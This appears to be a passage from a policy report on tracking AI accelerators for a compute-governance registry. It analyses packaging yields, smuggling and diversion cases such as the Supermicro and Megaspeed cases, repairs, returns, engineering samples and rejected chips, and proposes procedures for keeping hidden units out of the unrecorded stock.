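Outsiders can't estimate packaging yields precisely enough for a material balance. In its cost model for Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages work. It assumes a die yield of 40 to 70 percent, most likely 60 percent. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, packaging yields for this generation were low early in production and have improved since. In May 2026, Chen (2026) reported packaging yields above 98 percent in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*.

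These figures may not measure the same thing. Yield is higher for joining the dies to the interposer than for complete packages after final test, and higher for a mature product than for a new one. An inspector should ask which products and steps a figure covers. TrendForce, citing industry sources who spoke to CSIS, reported that about 75 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors had completed advanced packaging, so presumably a quarter fail at that stage.

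| Packaging yield | Failed packages among 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 10,000 |
| 75% | 50,000 |
| 65% | 70,000 |

High yields make verification easier. At a 98 percent yield, a plant could hide at most 4,000 working accelerators a month among its reported failures, and only if every reported failure were false. At 75 percent, it could hide the same number by falsifying only 8 percent of its reported failures.

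Capacity figures are hardly more precise. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so analysts estimate it in interposer wafers per month. Epoch AI puts it at 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. DIGITIMES had projected 88,000 for the end of 2026, while in June TrendForce (2026) cited an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. The high estimates now look more plausible, because a TSMC vice president quoted by Focus Taiwan expects the company's advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027. If CoWoS capacity grows at that rate, Epoch AI's range for 2025 would rise to at least 117,000 to 135,000 by the end of 2026.

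If about 15 interposers for the hypothetical accelerator fit on a wafer, the difference between 88,000 and 140,000 wafers a month is enough for 780,000 accelerators. No verifier could find a few thousand missing units by comparing public capacity estimates with sales, so the figures have to come from the plant's own production records.

A legitimate packaging line is harder to use in secret when capacity is short. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply, so an unrecorded batch at TSMC would probably have delayed a paying customer's order. That protection is likely to weaken. In its June report, TrendForce estimated the shortage at about 20 percent and expected it to halve by the end of the year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) described a further expansion.

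Other packagers are also growing, and TrendForce expected them to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Inspectors would have more plants to visit, but each handover between separate companies also produces a receipt that both can sign.

### Interposers and substrates as a third check

The 3,000 accelerators in the example need 3,000 interposers. A shortfall of that size in the plant's interposer account would support a suspicion raised by the dies or the memory. If the account balances, the inspector learns much less, because a builder could have ordered interposers from an older chip plant and left the packager's stock untouched.

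The interposer count is also less independent than the memory count. A foundry that packages its own dies can make the interposers too, in which case no second company has an invoice for them. Substrates usually come from specialised suppliers, whose invoices provide an outside record, but they are easier to replace than interposers. If a plant bought 213,000 substrates and can show only 210,000 in packages, scrap and stock, an inspector should ask about the other 3,000. The plant's records would show no gap, however, if a builder bought substrates elsewhere.

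The unit of count also needs a definition. The B200 uses a version of CoWoS in which small silicon bridges connect the dies, so an inspector who counted pieces of silicon would find several per package. Engineers measure package size in reticles, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, or about 850 square millimetres. Epoch AI expects TSMC's largest CoWoS packages to grow from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028. Going by area alone, a wafer has room for at most 15 of the smaller size or 5 of the larger. Focus Taiwan reports that the 14-reticle version will carry up to 20 HBM stacks. A verifier therefore can't convert a count of packaging wafers into accelerators without knowing which product the plant was making.

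Interposers and substrates are worth recording because the plant already has the figures. But a verifier who can check only two accounts properly should choose dies and memory.

### Could someone assemble accelerators from diverted parts?

Missing parts would matter little if nobody outside the known plants could assemble them. Assembly requires a clean room, machines that place the parts to within a few micrometres, and engineers who have experience with the process. It also requires an interposer that matches the contacts on the dies and the memory, and test programs and software that make the finished package work. Even TSMC had trouble with the first Blackwell packages. Thieves who stole a tray of Nvidia's dies would have none of this, and Nvidia keeps much of the necessary information secret.

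The answer is different for a state or a large company, as Huawei has shown. Patel and colleagues put its production at 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, many of them with dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Huawei had a great advantage over a thief because it had designed the dies itself and already had the layouts and software. Its production is therefore strong evidence that a company can assemble its own designs from diverted parts, but weak evidence that anyone could do so with Nvidia's designs.

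Export controls on the best equipment are only a partial obstacle. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese memory makers can stack HBM with older bonding machines, which are slower but don't add much to the cost. Older machines would probably work for packaging too, at least for a builder who needs a few thousand units and isn't in a hurry. At 15 interposers per wafer, 3,000 accelerators take 200 wafers, a small fraction of what TSMC processes in a day. A builder who had to buy new equipment would wait at least seven to nine months for delivery, according to Chen, and the orders could attract attention.

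An inexperienced builder would also need more parts. At a 50 percent packaging yield, 4,000 working accelerators would take 16,000 dies and 64,000 stacks, twice the loss that the verifier is trying to detect. But a verifier shouldn't count on this, since a builder with a trained workforce could achieve a much higher yield.

A plant that already makes registered accelerators is best able to assemble unregistered ones, because it has the parts, machines, test programs and staff to run an extra batch without building anything new. Inspectors could compare the logs from its bonding machines and final testers with the number of packages in its books. If the testers processed 203,000 packages in a month when the plant reported 200,000, and repeat tests don't account for the difference, the inspectors should ask where the other 3,000 are.

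## Following accelerators through servers, repairs and returns

A finished accelerator may stay in use for years, and the companies that build it into a server, sell it or repair it can separate it from its registry number.

### Which number is the accelerator?

An accelerator in a data centre comes with up to four kinds of number, one for each layer of hardware:

| Object | Where its number is | How it can part from the accelerator |
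|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Fuses on the die | Only if someone takes the package apart |
| Package | Marking on the outside, if the packager adds one | Someone removes or replaces the marking |
| Board | Label, usually with an electronic copy | A repairer moves the package to another board |
| Server | Label on the case, usually with an electronic copy | A technician takes the boards out |

Nvidia's management program, nvidia-smi, reports an installed accelerator's serial number, which matches the label on the board, and its UUID, which doesn't appear on any label. Operators have good reason to use the serial number in their inventories, because a technician can also read it at the rack. A registry that adopted these inventories would list boards, even if its rules were written for accelerators.

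The package is a better choice. It is the smallest object that works as an accelerator, and hardly anyone can get the dies out of it intact. The registry can use the codes of its dies, which the packager reports after final test, as the package's identity. For a package with two dies, either code should lead to the same entry. The board and the server are then just places where the package has been, and the registry records each with dates. For a package P1 that goes through one repair, the record might look like this:

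| Package | Board | Location | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | M1 | Server S1 | March 3 | June 10 |
| P1 | M2 | Repair centre | June 10 | June 24 |
| P1 | M2 | Server S7 | June 24 | |

If the repair centre scraps board M1 in July, the entry for P1 stays open because the record shows that P1 left that board in June.

Boards and accelerators don't always match one to one. An H100 module for large servers carries one package, but the boards in Nvidia's GB200 racks carry two, along with an ordinary processor. "GPU" (graphics processing unit), the usual word for Nvidia's accelerators, is also ambiguous. In March 2025 Nvidia announced its first Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the number of computing dies in it, but by January 2026 it was calling the rack NVL72, after the number of packages. A treaty party that declared 10,000 GPUs could therefore mean 10,000 packages or 10,000 dies, which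 would be 5,000 packages.

The registry also needs to record when someone takes an accelerator out of its server. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* mentions smuggling cases in which people did this after an inspection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires updates every 90 days, so an accelerator removed the day after an update could be gone for almost three months before the record had to change. An owner might also not consider removing a faulty board a move that needs advance notice. A registry should require owners to report every removal within days.

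### Counting servers

Inspectors can count servers more easily than accelerators because servers are large and labeled on the outside. Such a count can still fail badly, as a US criminal case shows. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that the defendants diverted large numbers of them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the company's purchases contained about 80,000 accelerators.

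Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the auditors counted dummies, non-working copies of servers that were already in China. If each server should have held eight accelerators, the audit would have recorded almost 17,000 accelerators as present when they were not there.

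The indictment says that some of the same dummies were in place for US Department of Commerce officials in December 2025, and that surveillance cameras recorded people putting serial-number stickers on them beforehand. One of the defendants, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the people involved deceived it.

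A registry of server serial numbers would not have helped if the stickers carried the real servers' numbers, as was presumably intended. The inspectors needed to read the accelerators' own identifiers, which requires a working server. Software can report a false identifier, so a cryptographic signature from the accelerator is better proof. Since the H100, Nvidia has built a private key into each of its data-centre accelerators. The inspector supplies a random number, the accelerator signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate for that unit. The inspector should first disconnect the server from all networks, because a dummy could otherwise pass the random number to a real accelerator elsewhere.

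Inspectors wouldn't have to test every server. If half of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, four random tests would have had a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If all had been dummies, one test would have been enough. A warehouse may lack the power and cooling to run many AI servers at once, but it can probably run one at a time. Otherwise, inspectors can take a few to a data centre.

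A check on electricity could have raised suspicion earlier. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that servers worth $2.5 billion would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand, where the reported buyer is located, has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Prosecutors say the defendants helped produce false leases to make the buyer's capacity look sufficient. A registry could ask the data centre's operator and the electricity company to confirm such a lease, since neither relies on the buyer's paperwork.

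Even an accurate count of servers doesn't show how many accelerators they contain. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that Singapore had charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators. A common AI server holds eight. A single server in a GB200 rack holds four, and the whole rack, which suppliers may sell as one system, holds 72. The 917 servers could therefore contain 3,668 accelerators, 7,336 or, if each is a whole rack, about 66,000.

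Purchase records often leave out the accelerators too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for almost 300 servers worth $92 million. The invoices give the server models but don't make clear which accelerators were inside. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the group could count only those the documents mentioned. If server makers had to send the registry a list of the accelerators in every server they shipped, officials could use a server's number to look up which accelerators it contained.

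### The missing 50,000 at Megaspeed

The largest known gap between an import total and an inventory involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported hardware with at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI thinks most of these 50,000 were of the Blackwell generation and estimates their combined computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, eleven times the 10,000 mark used in this report.

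The word "equivalent" suggests that Nvidia converted servers and racks into GPUs instead of reading each accelerator's identifier. A rack with room for 72 accelerators would then count as 72 even if some were missing, so the true gap could be larger than 50,000. It could also be smaller, because some hardware may have been in places that Nvidia had not yet visited. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials had found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

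Warranty replacements could also explain part of the difference. When a supplier replaces a failed accelerator, the customer sends it back and imports another, so an import total includes both. But if Nvidia had replaced 5 percent of the 136,000, this would explain only 6,800 of the missing units.

According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Its chief executive has said that Nvidia counted every one. However, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

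On December 8, 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. In *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, Scribner (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a Chinese executive of financing servers for Megaspeed, helping to arrange their shipment to China and using his own companies to hide the real customers. No court has ruled on these allegations, and they don't establish how many of the missing 50,000 went to China.

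The dispute would be much easier to settle with identifiers. The server makers would have given the registry a list of identifiers for at least 136,000 accelerators, and the inspectors would have ticked off each one they read. Nvidia could then have published the number still unticked after each visit, and customs officers elsewhere would have known which identifiers to look for. Identifiers also prevent double counting. If inspectors only count units at one warehouse in October and another in December, they can't tell whether some of the hardware moved between the two warehouses.

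The list has to come from every company that sells servers, because Nvidia doesn't supply all of its customers directly. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's imports continued after Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off. At the average price of the earlier imports, $787 million would buy about 23,000 accelerators, though newer models cost more. Shipping records also list a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

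### A serial number traced from Shanghai

Gigabyte used its records to make a rare successful trace. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell accelerators was in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days after the report, Gigabyte said it had matched the numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) both reported the announcement.

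Gigabyte had kept the numbers, so the match took a weekend, but it came about a year after the sale. The company's record ended with the delivery to Malaysia. It had relied on the customer's written promise not to divert the servers, and it said it didn't know how they had reached Shanghai. A registry that required the customer to report each transfer, backed by inspections, might have shown months earlier that the system was missing.

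Journalists learned of the system because its owners had used it to borrow money. Reuters reported that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI computing equipment as security for loans, much of it at the same Shanghai address. Lenders want to know exactly what they can seize, so loan registers are likely to contain serial numbers. A verifier can use these registers, insurance policies and tax invoices as outside sources, although a secret government project would leave few such documents.

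Nvidia now wants continuing reports from some customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The programme, like other checks that only work while chips are running, would miss accelerators in boxes or repair centres. Customers who don't need the partner title can also stay out of it.

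### Graphics cards rebuilt for AI work

Most registry proposals would cover data-centre hardware but leave out graphics cards for computer games, which use similar processors. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe workshops in China that rebuild these cards for AI. They usually start with Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has one large logic die and 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory. A workshop moves the processor and memory chips to a new board with room for twice as many memory chips. The finished card has 48 gigabytes of memory and a slimmer cooler that lets several cards fit side by side in a server.

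Rebuilding a card adds no dies and doesn't speed up its arithmetic. The extra memory lets it run larger AI models, and the slimmer shape makes it more practical in a data centre. The original board, with its serial number, ends up as scrap, so only the die's own identifier could still connect the rebuilt card to the one Nvidia sold.

Whether such a card crosses a registry's threshold depends on how the registry defines it. US export rules set a limit of 4,800 points on a chip's processing performance. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since late 2023. Nvidia then introduced a slower version for China, the 4090D, which scores about 4,700. A registry with the same limit would list the 4090 but not the 4090D, and doubling the memory would not change that, because memory is not part of the score. A registry restricted to data-centre products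 would list neither. Any registry that begins with finished accelerators would have no entries for loose processors and memory chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets limits for a whole cluster, and rebuilding does matter there. A 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit performance, so matching 16 H100s takes 96 of them. But 54 original cards, or only 27 rebuilt ones, are enough to exceed the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Those 27 cards together have less computing power than five H100s. If the treaty's definition of an AI chip covers gaming processors, an owner could therefore cross the memory limit by having existing cards rebuilt, without buying more.

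The reports mostly describe individual workshops and offers for sale, which is enough to establish that the trade exists but not to estimate its size. It would take about 60,000 of these cards to provide 10,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia sells millions of gaming cards a year, so supply would be sufficient, but 60,000 cards would need far more space and electricity than 4,000 of the hypothetical accelerators. The cards also lack Nvidia's fast links between processors, so they are a poor choice for training the largest models.

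The registry should leave out gaming cards until someone puts them in a data centre, because tracking millions of private owners would bring little benefit. Once installed there, the cards should count towards the cluster's limit with the memory they actually have. Inspectors should read the amount of memory from the running card, since the model name is no longer a reliable guide to it once a card has been rebuilt.

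### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Some of the same workshops repair data-centre accelerators. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters story from July 2025, reported that about a dozen small companies did this work, according to two of them in Shenzhen. They mainly repair H100s, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China, and older A100s, whose sale there was banned in 2022. One of the two had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before starting on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers.

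That company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per repair, or about $1,400 to $2,800. The other repairs up to 200 accelerators a month, for about 10 percent of each one's original price. Either repair is cheap compared with buying a replacement. According to the story, a server with eight H20s, the weaker model that Nvidia designed for China, costs more than 1 million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan per H20. An H100 is better for training, and repairing one at the first company's rates costs at most a sixth as much as buying an H20.

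Reuters could not count the repairs across the industry. If each of a dozen companies handled between 200 and 500 a month, the total would be 29,000 to 72,000 a year, but the two that talked to Reuters may be larger than the rest, and their figures are maximums. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. If all these figures are right, between 58,000 and 360,000 accelerators would be in use. That range is compatible with Epoch AI's central estimate that smugglers brought 169,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. The repair figures can't confirm the estimate, because the range is so wide and Chinese companies bought many of the A100s legally before the ban.

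The story is better evidence of how long diverted accelerators stay in use. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its support was a "nonstarter", but customers pay for thousands of repairs, so they evidently find the products worth keeping in use. Some estimates of a country's computing power assume that chips retire after a fixed number of years. A verifier should instead keep missing accelerators on the books as long as missing parts, because repairs can increase the hidden stock. If 100,000 accelerators a year disappear into a country and each lasts four years, the hidden stock levels off at 400,000. Repairs that extend their life to seven years would raise it to 700,000.

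The Reuters story doesn't show that anyone assembles new accelerators from parts. The services it lists all start with an existing accelerator: software tests, fan repairs, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. A shop can combine two broken units into one that works, but it can't end up with more accelerators than it had packages. Replacing an H100's memory would also be different from replacing a gaming card's, because the H100's HBM stacks are inside the package. Reuters doesn't say whether any of the shops can do it.

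The shops need replacement parts, though. The number of working units slowly falls if they take parts from accelerators that are beyond repair, but it can stay level for years if they buy new boards. Large orders for accelerator boards from companies without any registered accelerators would give a verifier a clue to where the hidden ones were.

### A procedure for returns

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective accelerator under warranty, which normally lasts three years. This produces a steady flow of failed units back to the manufacturer and replacements out to customers. For a registry, each return is a period when an accelerator is out of its owner's hands and difficult to identify, because it may no longer switch on. A procedure with five steps would keep track of it:

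1. **Open a case.** The owner reports the failure under the package's identifier, before anyone takes the unit off the premises. If the accelerator no longer responds, the owner gives the number on the board and the registry looks up which package it carries. The entry changes to "in return", with the owner still responsible.
2. **Log the receipt.** The repair centre signs for the unit and reads its die identifier through the test port, which may work even when the rest of the accelerator doesn't. Custody passes only if the identifier matches the case. An empty board, or one with a different package, stays the owner's problem.
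3. **Record the parts removed.** If the repairer separates the package from its board, the registry ends that link and lists each part with its new location. Parts that go into stock remain on the repair centre's account.
4. **Link the replacement to the failed unit.** The replacement has its own entry, which refers to the case. It must not take over the old serial number, even if that would suit the customer's inventory system.
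5. **Close the case.** A repaired unit has to pass a working test under its own identifier, and whoever receives it next has to sign for it. A unit beyond repair stays open until its verified destruction, which the next section covers.

Manufacturers often send the replacement before the failed unit comes back, so that the customer loses less time. The customer then has two registry entries for a few weeks, one for the working unit and one for the unit being returned. The registry should set a deadline for returning the failed unit, because otherwise a customer could easily report a working accelerator as broken, receive a second one and keep both. The repaired unit may go to a different customer as a replacement, which is harmless if its registry entry moves with it.

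The procedure has to cover independent repairers, since owners will turn to them once the warranty expires. Large cloud companies also repair hardware themselves and keep spares on site. They would have to open repair cases too, even if the accelerator never leaves the building, and let an outside inspector check a sample of the results.

### How many units faulty records could lose

Suppose that a registry covers N accelerators, that owners return a share r of them each year, and that the repair centres wrongly close a share w of the cases. A wrongly closed case is one where the record says that a unit is repaired or destroyed, but nobody can show the unit or its remains. The number lost each year is

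L = N × r × w

With one million accelerators, 5 percent returned and 2 percent of those cases wrongly closed, L is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1,000. Many of the 1,000 will be clerical mistakes, such as a unit that is still on a shelf. But nobody can tell these from thefts using the registry, which would help a thief. If the units are the hypothetical accelerator with 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the loss reaches the mark of 10,000 H100-equivalents in four years.

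Five percent may be too low. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributed 58.7 percent of them, or about 246, to problems with the GPUs and their memory. That is 1.5 percent of the accelerators in 54 days, or about 10 percent a year. The return rate was probably lower, because restarting or resetting a GPU clears some faults and a single faulty unit can interrupt a job more than once, but Meta's figures don't show how much lower.

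The Shenzhen repairers' figure of one repair every two to five years is much higher, and means that 20 to 50 percent of accelerators need a repair each year. Their customers have run some of these chips around the clock for years without the manufacturer's support, and the repairers have a commercial reason to describe repairs as necessary. The figure is a poor guide to a new, well-maintained fleet, but it may be reasonable for an old one.

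| Returns per year | Cases among one million units | Wrongly closed at 2% | Time to lose 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 4 years |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2 years |
| 20% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1 year |
| 50% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 5 months |

A registry's designer can't do much about how often accelerators fail, but can reduce w, the share of cases wrongly closed. Keeping losses below 4,000 units over ten years requires w to be under 0.8 percent at a 5 percent return rate, and under 0.4 percent at a 10 percent return rate.

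An inspector can measure w by picking closed cases at random and asking to see either the repaired accelerator running or proof that it was destroyed. If 2 percent of cases are false, 114 checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.8 percent are false, the same chance requires 287 checks. Both numbers are small compared with 50,000 cases a year, and inspectors could do much of the work for repaired units remotely, using signed identifiers.

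If a return takes 60 days on average, a registry with 50,000 returns a year will have about 8,200 accelerators being returned at any time, twice the 4,000 that matter. The registry should therefore also list open returns by age and send an inspector when one has been open much longer than usual.

Returns can also help a verifier find owners who no longer have their accelerators. At a 5 percent annual return rate, a company with 50,000 accelerators should open about 2,500 cases a year. If it opens none, an inspector should ask to see the accelerators, though the company may simply have new hardware or a good stock of spares. A normal number of returns is weaker evidence, because a smuggler could bring failed units back from abroad and return them under the front company's name.

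## Accounting for engineering samples, rejects and scrap

A registry that starts at sale includes failed accelerators that customers return, but it misses some working hardware. It has no entries for engineering samples, because the designer lends them instead of selling them, or for rejects, because the plant never finishes them. Scrap may once have had an entry, but its owner has written it off and no longer expects to see it again.

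| Item | Usual holder | What may still work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering sample | Designer, or a company that borrowed it | All of it | Loan agreement, customs papers |
| Failed logic die | Test contractor or packaging plant | Most of its circuits | Wafer map |
| Failed HBM stack | Memory maker | Part of the memory, or all of it at a lower speed | Memory maker's test log |
| Failed package | Packaging plant | Dies, memory or both | Final-test log |
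| Scrap | Plant's waste store, then a recycler | Anything that nobody has destroyed | Write-off, waste papers |

### How designers lend samples

Server makers need working accelerators months before launch to design boards and cooling around them. Accelerator designers say little in public about how they lend these samples, but Intel's *Definition of Engineering Sample (ES) Processors* sets out the terms for ordinary processors. Intel lends samples to computer makers and software companies under a non-disclosure or special loan agreement. The samples remain Intel's property, and nobody may resell them. Intel lends samples of its Xeon server processors on similar terms.

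Engineering samples often have more features than the production version, because partners need to test them. They may lack a brand name or speed marking, and some have no marking at all, so a registry that identifies units by their labels could not list them. Software such as Intel's identification tool can sometimes recognise them. The die identifier is more reliable, but only if the designer has it burned into the first trial dies as well as the production ones, so a registry should require this.

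Taiwan's customs rules already require companies to report some loans. Many chip plants in Taiwan are in special parks where companies hold imported goods duty-free and must account for them. ASE (2026), for example, is constructing two buildings for AI chip work in one such park. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Management Regulations Governing Bonded Business in Technology Industrial Parks* (2023) requires the lender and borrower to report a loan of duty-free parts or products within five days, and the borrower to return them within three months. Goods that leave a park for testing or repair must return within six months, or a year with an extension.

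Hsinchu Science Park's *新竹科學園區生產性貨品出區放行單* (2022), the slip that accompanies goods out of the park where TSMC has its headquarters, has spaces for the part number, quantity, value, destination and reason for leaving, but not for serial numbers. A borrower could therefore return a dead unit in place of a working one of the same type, and the slip would still match.

Customs also closes cases that a verifier would have to keep open. If a borrower doesn't return a part in time, the loan becomes subject to the rules for sales. If someone steals a part, the owner reports the theft to the police and Customs, pays the tax and removes the part from the ledger. This is reasonable if the government only cares about the tax, but paying it doesn't help anyone find the part.

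### Samples on the second-hand market

Some engineering samples end up for sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market*, Chinese sellers offered a version of Nvidia's A100 accelerator that Nvidia had never put on the market. It had 124 computing units switched on, compared with 108 in the standard A100. One variant also had a sixth working HBM stack, which brought its memory to 96 gigabytes, and cost between $18,000 and $19,800. It had no warranty or official software support.

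Tom's Hardware could not determine whether these were samples from Nvidia's laboratory or a special model for one customer. Either way, a registry of retail products would not have listed them. Fourteen of the 96-gigabyte cards would cost $250,000 to $280,000 in total and exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The material balance would also be wrong, because an inspector who used the retail parts list would count five stacks per card instead of six.

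The origin of another sample is clearer, though it is only a gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased Nvidia RTX 3080 Ti 20GB Founders Edition engineering sample* describes a card that sold on eBay for $1,999 with a sticker reading "Not for sale, for development only." Mein-MMO's *Deal on eBay surprises users* reports that the buyer received it in July 2025 and, after some difficulty getting it to work, wrote about it on Reddit that December.

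Such sales are common for ordinary processors. Partridge, in *Identifying Intel Engineering Samples*, found 97 listings for Intel samples and 11 for AMD samples in 2021. When a user told Intel about samples for sale, its support staff passed the message to the legal and security departments. These samples came to light because someone advertised them, but a borrower who quietly kept and used one would not attract such attention. A list of overdue loans, with each unit's identifier, would reveal the loss whether the borrower sold the sample or kept it.

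### When a sample should get its entry

A registry could open a sample's entry when the designer first ships it to someone else. The borrower's signed receipt would give the registry a second record of the transfer, and the many early samples that never leave the laboratory would need no entries. But companies such as Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, where they could run thousands of chips labelled as samples without shipping any to a borrower.

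First power-on, the first time anyone runs the complete package, is therefore the better starting point. This often happens on the packaging plant's tester, so the plant can report it along with the identifiers of the dies inside. If the designer does the first test, the plant should report the package when shipping it, and the designer should confirm within days whether it works. The registry can keep the product's name and performance in a part of the entry that only a few inspectors can read, since engineers may object to revealing unreleased products.

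When the designer lends the sample, the registry also records the borrower, the address and the return date. Even a loan of one server matters, because a server with eight of the hypothetical accelerators provides 20 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16. The treaty's 14-day notice period would also apply to the loan, since it covers every transfer, not only sales.

When a borrower returns an engineering sample to its designer, the registry should end the loan but keep the entry open, because the sample still works. If the designer later sells the sample or puts it into regular use, it keeps the same entry. The registry should close the entry only after verified destruction, and a lost sample should stay on the list of missing units.

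### Rejects that still compute

Chip makers sort their products into grades, which is called binning. PhoneArena's *TSMC tossing silicon wafers in garbage cans near fabs* explains that a chip with one faulty core out of eight can be sold as a seven-core chip. Nvidia does this with its accelerators. The A100's die has 128 computing units and the retail version uses 108 of them, so Nvidia can sell a die with up to 20 faulty units as a full-price A100.

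A die with 21 faulty units fails the A100's specification, even though its 107 good units are 99 percent of the number in an A100 as sold. The die becomes a product if Nvidia sells a lower model that can use it, and a reject otherwise. If demand for that model falls, Nvidia may scrap the same die. "Reject" is therefore a commercial grade, and an inspector can't take it as evidence that a die is useless.

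Some rejects are useless, because a short circuit in the power supply or a fault in circuits that all the units share can ruin the whole die. The makers don't publish what share of rejects could still run, but even a small share would matter. The example plant in the section on packaging records 180,000 failed dies a month. If a tenth of them could run at half speed, they would be enough for 9,000 accelerators with two dies each. At 1.25 H100-equivalents apiece, one month's rejects would provide 11,250, which is above the 10,000 mark. The builder would also need 72,000 HBM stacks, so good memory records would still limit how many of these accelerators could be built undetected.

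Memory rejects vary in the same way. A stack may fail because it is too slow for the fastest accelerator, or because one section doesn't respond. HBM has independent channels, so a processor could in principle use the ones that still work, although the accelerator's designer could set this up far more easily than a thief could.

Failed packages deserve the most attention because the difficult assembly work is already done. A package with two dies and eight memory stacks may fail final test because one stack has a bad connection, even though everything else works. With the right software settings, it might still work as an accelerator with an eighth less memory. The final-test log should therefore record why each package failed and which of its parts still work.

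### How rejects return to the market

The chip industry has known for years that rejected parts can get back onto the market. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne describes a case at a previous employer. After a lengthy investigation, the company traced devices returned by customers to parts that had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain, which somebody had then picked up and distributed. It discovered the problem only because of the returns. A record of what happened to each reject would have shown where the parts left the supply chain.

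Plants can also make more parts than the customer ordered. Daniel DiMase, whose company Aerocyonics works on counterfeit prevention, says in the same article that these extra parts and test rejects can return to the market without proof of where they came from. CALCE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists packaging and testing companies, scrap and overproduced parts among the possible sources of counterfeits (CALCE 2017).

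The industry's own rules leave much for each company to decide. In *JEDEC's New JESD243*, Metzger (2016) criticised JESD243, a standard on counterfeit parts, for requiring manufacturers to have a policy on production overruns without saying what it should contain. The standard does require manufacturers to check returned parts against their records before restocking them. JEDEC has since revised the standard as JESD243A, which still describes its contents as "best commercial practices".

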